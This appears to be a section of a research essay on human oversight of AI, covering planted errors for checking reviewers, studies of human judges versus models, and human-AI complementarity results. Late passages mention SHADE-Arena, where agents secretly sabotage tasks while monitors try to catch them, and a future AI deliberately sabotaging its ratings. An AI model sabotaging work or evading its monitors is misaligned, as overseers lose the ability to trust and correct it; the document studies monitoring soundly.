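An error that people notice and models miss could support both claims. Researchers have begun to collect flaws that experts catch and models do not. Suppose the employer adds ten such errors to the 400 approvals, and that people who open an item spot 60% of them while the best available model spots 10%. With a pass mark of four, a careful person passes 95% of the time and a model standing in for one passes 1.3% of the time, for a likelihood ratio of about 74. Someone who skips half of the items passes 35% of the time, so the employer would still need the 20 ordinary errors to measure effort.

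The reviewer can't tell which items contain planted errors, so a human has to look at everything to pass. This holds only if the errors are varied. If every error were a misplaced object in a screenshot, for example, a reviewer could glance at the screenshots and leave the rest to a chatbot.

The planted errors would also work only for a limited time, like the puzzles that CAPTCHA designers select because current models fail them. If a new model spotted 50% of the ten errors instead of 10%, a stand-in would pass 83% of the time and the ratio would fall to 1.1. Scores would stay high, so the employer might not notice. To find out, it would have to test each new model on the planted errors itself.

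Planted errors can no longer show that a human did the review once there are none left that people catch and models miss. By then, a human reviewer would also help a model catch few additional mistakes, at least of the kinds an employer can plant. The employer might still need a person for legal reasons, or because the work is meant to record what people prefer.

### What the errors would cost

A rough calculation suggests that ordinary errors are affordable and human-only errors much less so. Suppose each reviewer handles 400 approvals a week and sees 20 planted errors, never the same one twice. Each reviewer then needs 1,000 errors for a 50-week year. If an expert paid $60 an hour takes half an hour to write and check each error, the set costs $30,000, or $600 per reviewer if 50 reviewers share it.

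For the human-only errors, the expert must also test each candidate on the best models and on several people. If one candidate in ten passes, each usable error costs $300 in writing time alone. At ten usable errors a week, the expert would produce 500 a year for $150,000, or $3,000 per reviewer. The release of a new model could make most of them useless in a day.

Sharing the errors keeps the cost down but makes leaks more likely, since one reviewer can warn the others. Airports reduce this problem by inserting the same weapon image into different bags. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the system used each threat image about 376 times a year on average. An employer could move a wrong price or file path from one task to another, and a model could write many of the variations. An error that only humans can catch would need retesting after each move, because the new setting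 might make it obvious to a model or invisible to a person.

Planted errors in an agent's work can also cause harm if the reviewer misses them, because a command runs once it is approved. Airport tests avoid this risk because the planted gun is only an X-ray image. The employer's software would have to block every planted command after approval, and remove every planted mistake from code or documents before anyone used them.

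## Experiments in which human judges know what the model does not

An employer can plant errors that only people catch as long as people know or notice things that models don't. The same advantage can make an oversight method look successful in an experiment. Judges who happen to know some answers that the model gets wrong will outperform it even if they can't tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

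### Knowing the answer or judging the model

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested a very simple form of scalable oversight, in which people chatted with a model before answering hard questions. The questions came from MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. People who chatted with the model did better than either unassisted people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped participants find its weaknesses.

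In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.52 messages per question when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, but the QuALITY conversations did not.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy would have been useless on QuALITY, so something else must explain participants' success there. The evidence that participants used the strategy on MMLU is also indirect. People probably ask more about harder questions, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped.

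A small calculation shows how the strategy can beat both the person and the model. Suppose a person is sure of a share $k$ of the questions and is right about a share $q$ of those. The model is right about a share $a$ of all questions, whether or not the person is sure. The gain over the model alone is then

$$k\,(q-a)$$

If the person is sure of 20% of the questions and right about 95% of those, a model with 70% accuracy gains five points. At 90% accuracy the gain is one point, and at 98% the person makes the result slightly worse. The person doesn't evaluate the model's answers in any of these cases.

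In the longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink because future models will probably have more complete factual knowledge, leaving fewer questions on which a judge knows better than the model.

### Two experiments without the head start

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers.

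The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific for the preliminary experiment and gave each person four questions. Participants got 55% right on their own. They then questioned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

Participants who read the arguments finished with 73% right, and the others with 69%. The model alone scored 75%, which was significantly higher than only the 69%. With little knowledge of their own to contribute, participants did no better than they would have by copying the model every time.

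Participants did correct some of the model's mistakes. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per participant, and participants got 72 of these right, though guessing at random would have got about 96 right. The participant reported already knowing the answer in only one of the 72 cases. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. Those 40 are examples of real oversight, but Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model that was consistently wrong or good at lying.

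The main experiment gave people more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each, at $17.50 per question. They read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They recorded their screens and were not allowed to use chatbots. The rules did let them find a substitute, and at least one had somebody else do the task. For half of the participants, GPT-4 also wrote a list of points to research to help them check its answer.

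The list made no significant difference. Participants who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone answered 75% correctly. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Offering some participants $15 for each correct answer did not remove the bias.

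Ten other people answered the questions using web searches but no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI held the best judges back. The narrower spread among the 106 is consistent with most of them deferring to the same answers.

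Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, with non-expert judges and two-choice questions. The models were also old. More elaborate methods may do better, but they can show the same trend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work on four oversight games, including debates and attempts to hide a flaw in code, in which every method became less successful as the overseen model grew stronger.

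### Long answers with marked errors

To test whether judges notice errors, researchers need answers whose errors they already know. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of such answers. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth combines law, surgery and Lojban. Each contains long solutions that specialists checked, with notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Some of the flaws are deliberate, like seeded errors. For the science questions, GPT-4 drafted false solutions and specialists rewrote most of them to be more convincing.

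In *FindTheFlaws*, a judge has to decide whether a solution is correct and, if not, identify the error. In March 2025, Lojban was the only subject on which experts clearly outperformed all five models tested. A 2026 version added three newer models. The table shows how often experts and the best of the eight models identified the error, leaving out two datasets without human scores.

| Material | Experts | Best model |
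|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34% | 80% |
| Surgery | 85% | 82% |
| Law | 59% | 82% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments that misjudge a program | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments that judge a program correctly for bad reasons | 26% | 40% |

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, matched the Lojban expert at identifying errors, so the expert's lead lasted about a month after the dataset appeared. The experts' small lead in surgery is well within the margin of error, and that lead has probably disappeared too, since the newest model tested dates from May 2025.

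The experts' scores measure agreement with other experts as well as skill. An answer counted only if another model, Claude, judged that it described the same problem as the expert's note. The 34% score for medicine came from a single clinician, and a panel might have done better. The researchers had also chosen the medical questions so that an early version of GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. As with CAPTCHAs, selecting for one model's weaknesses gave little protection against later models.

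The last row may matter most for oversight, because a reviewer who checks only the conclusion would see nothing wrong with those arguments. Newer models still miss some subtle flaws. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw, and often failed to notice it. They tended to reward detailed and conventional designs even when those features contained the flaw. This gives humans an advantage only if they catch more of the same flaws than models do.

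### Where adding a person helps

Researchers use the term human-AI complementarity for cases where people and a model together do better than either alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combinations did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, combining them improved on the people's results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people lowered its results by 0.54 standard deviations. Most of those experiments used older and simpler systems, but doctors given GPT-4 show a similar pattern. They scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

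Three newer studies tested complementarity on work closer to AI oversight. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had people and an AI fact-checker judge sentences written by Google's Gemini. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered knowledge, reading, reasoning and detecting deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that included spotting bias and unsafe plans. Rishub Jain worked on all three, so they are not fully independent.

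| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,918 | 1,586 | 3,957 |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right where the model was wrong | Not reported | 8.9% of items | 12.7% of items |
| Best combination without assistance | 89.3% | 69.3% | About equal to the better source, on average |

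The fact-checking study shows the clearest gain. Its AI gave a confidence score with each verdict, and the researchers sent people the 280 sentences it was least confident about. People were right on 71.3% of those and the AI on 60.5%, so using people's verdicts for them raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure it.

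Xu and colleagues found a 0.4-point gain with GPT-5-mini, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and source. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model, whichever was better.

Shi and colleagues still see a large opportunity. A perfect rule for choosing between the people's answers and those of the model, here Claude Sonnet, would raise accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But some of that gain could come from lucky guesses. On questions with two possible answers, someone flipping a coin would be right on about half of those the model got wrong, and a perfect rule would raise accuracy by choosing those correct guesses. People in this study were right on 36.7% of the questions the model got wrong, so some of the 12.7-point gain is probably luck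 that no real rule could exploit.

### Evidence helps more than verdicts

In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of an assistant that helped people judge the sentences about which the AI was unsure. The only version that significantly improved accuracy showed search results and quotations from sources, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. It raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Using the AI's verdicts where it was confident, and majority votes by people with this help where it was not, brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

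Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that such over-reliance could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

The benefit of showing evidence didn't last either. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, made the raters less accurate.

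Shi and colleagues found the same danger on a larger scale. One kind of help showed people the model's three most likely answers, with reasons. Overall accuracy barely changed, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet alone got wrong. Another kind split each task into smaller questions, most of which Gemini had already answered, and accuracy on Gemini's mistakes fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People also recognised 90% of unsafe plans without help, but 81% with the first kind and 85% with the second. The drops in accuracy on the models' mistakes were large and similar for both kinds of help, but the researchers did not design these comparisons to prove that the help caused them.

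People don't always copy the AI's answers. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o or a small Llama model scored higher than they did on their own, even on questions the AI could not solve alone. Both models are old, however, and left people plenty of room to contribute.

### From one task to trust in oversight

When people add something on one of these tasks, the results support the claim that those people, with that kind of help, can catch that kind of mistake by that model, but not that they can be trusted to oversee AI in general. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends that models replace human evaluators only on tasks and criteria where tests have established that the models are reliable, and the same standard seems fair for people.

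The choice of tasks also affects the result. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a model scored below 70% in an initial screening. That makes sense for studying complementarity, since nobody can improve on a perfect model, but people would probably correct a much smaller share of a model's everyday work.

There is still a good case for giving people the tasks on which they add information. On other tasks, their verdicts either repeat the model's or make the result worse. In the fact-checking study, people produced the whole gain by rating 15% of the sentences. A person can also be a better second opinion than another model. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's mistakes overlapped less with a model's than Sonnet's and Gemini's did with each other (a correlation of 0.41 versus 0.60). Jain and colleagues also point out that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about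 what people want.

The main objection is that the reviewer may miss the dangerous errors. Suppose an agent makes 95 minor errors and five serious ones, and its reviewer catches 60% of the minor errors and 10% of the serious ones. If a serious error does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, the reviewer catches 57.5% of all the errors but prevents only 18% of the harm.

Real reviewers may have blind spots like this. In SHADE-Arena, one of the tests that Xu and colleagues used, reviewers judge whether an agent is secretly sabotaging its task. People noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. Overall, people were right 42% of the time and the model 58%. An employer who tested reviewers only on fraud-like cases would overestimate how well they catch other kinds of sabotage.

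Sending people only the items on which a model has low confidence has a related weakness. On the deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted which of its answers were right no better than chance, so it could not be used to pick out the cases that needed a person. Splitting a task into smaller questions also failed on these tasks. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was being deceptive.

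A poor score on these tests doesn't prove that people are useless as overseers. Xu and colleagues tested members of the public against one small model, and specialists might add much more. Jain and colleagues also give a reason to keep people involved that doesn't depend on accuracy: a future AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings. A person protects against this only by judging independently. Jain and colleagues cite research in which asking people to commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance, though this would not help if those people had already asked their own chatbot.
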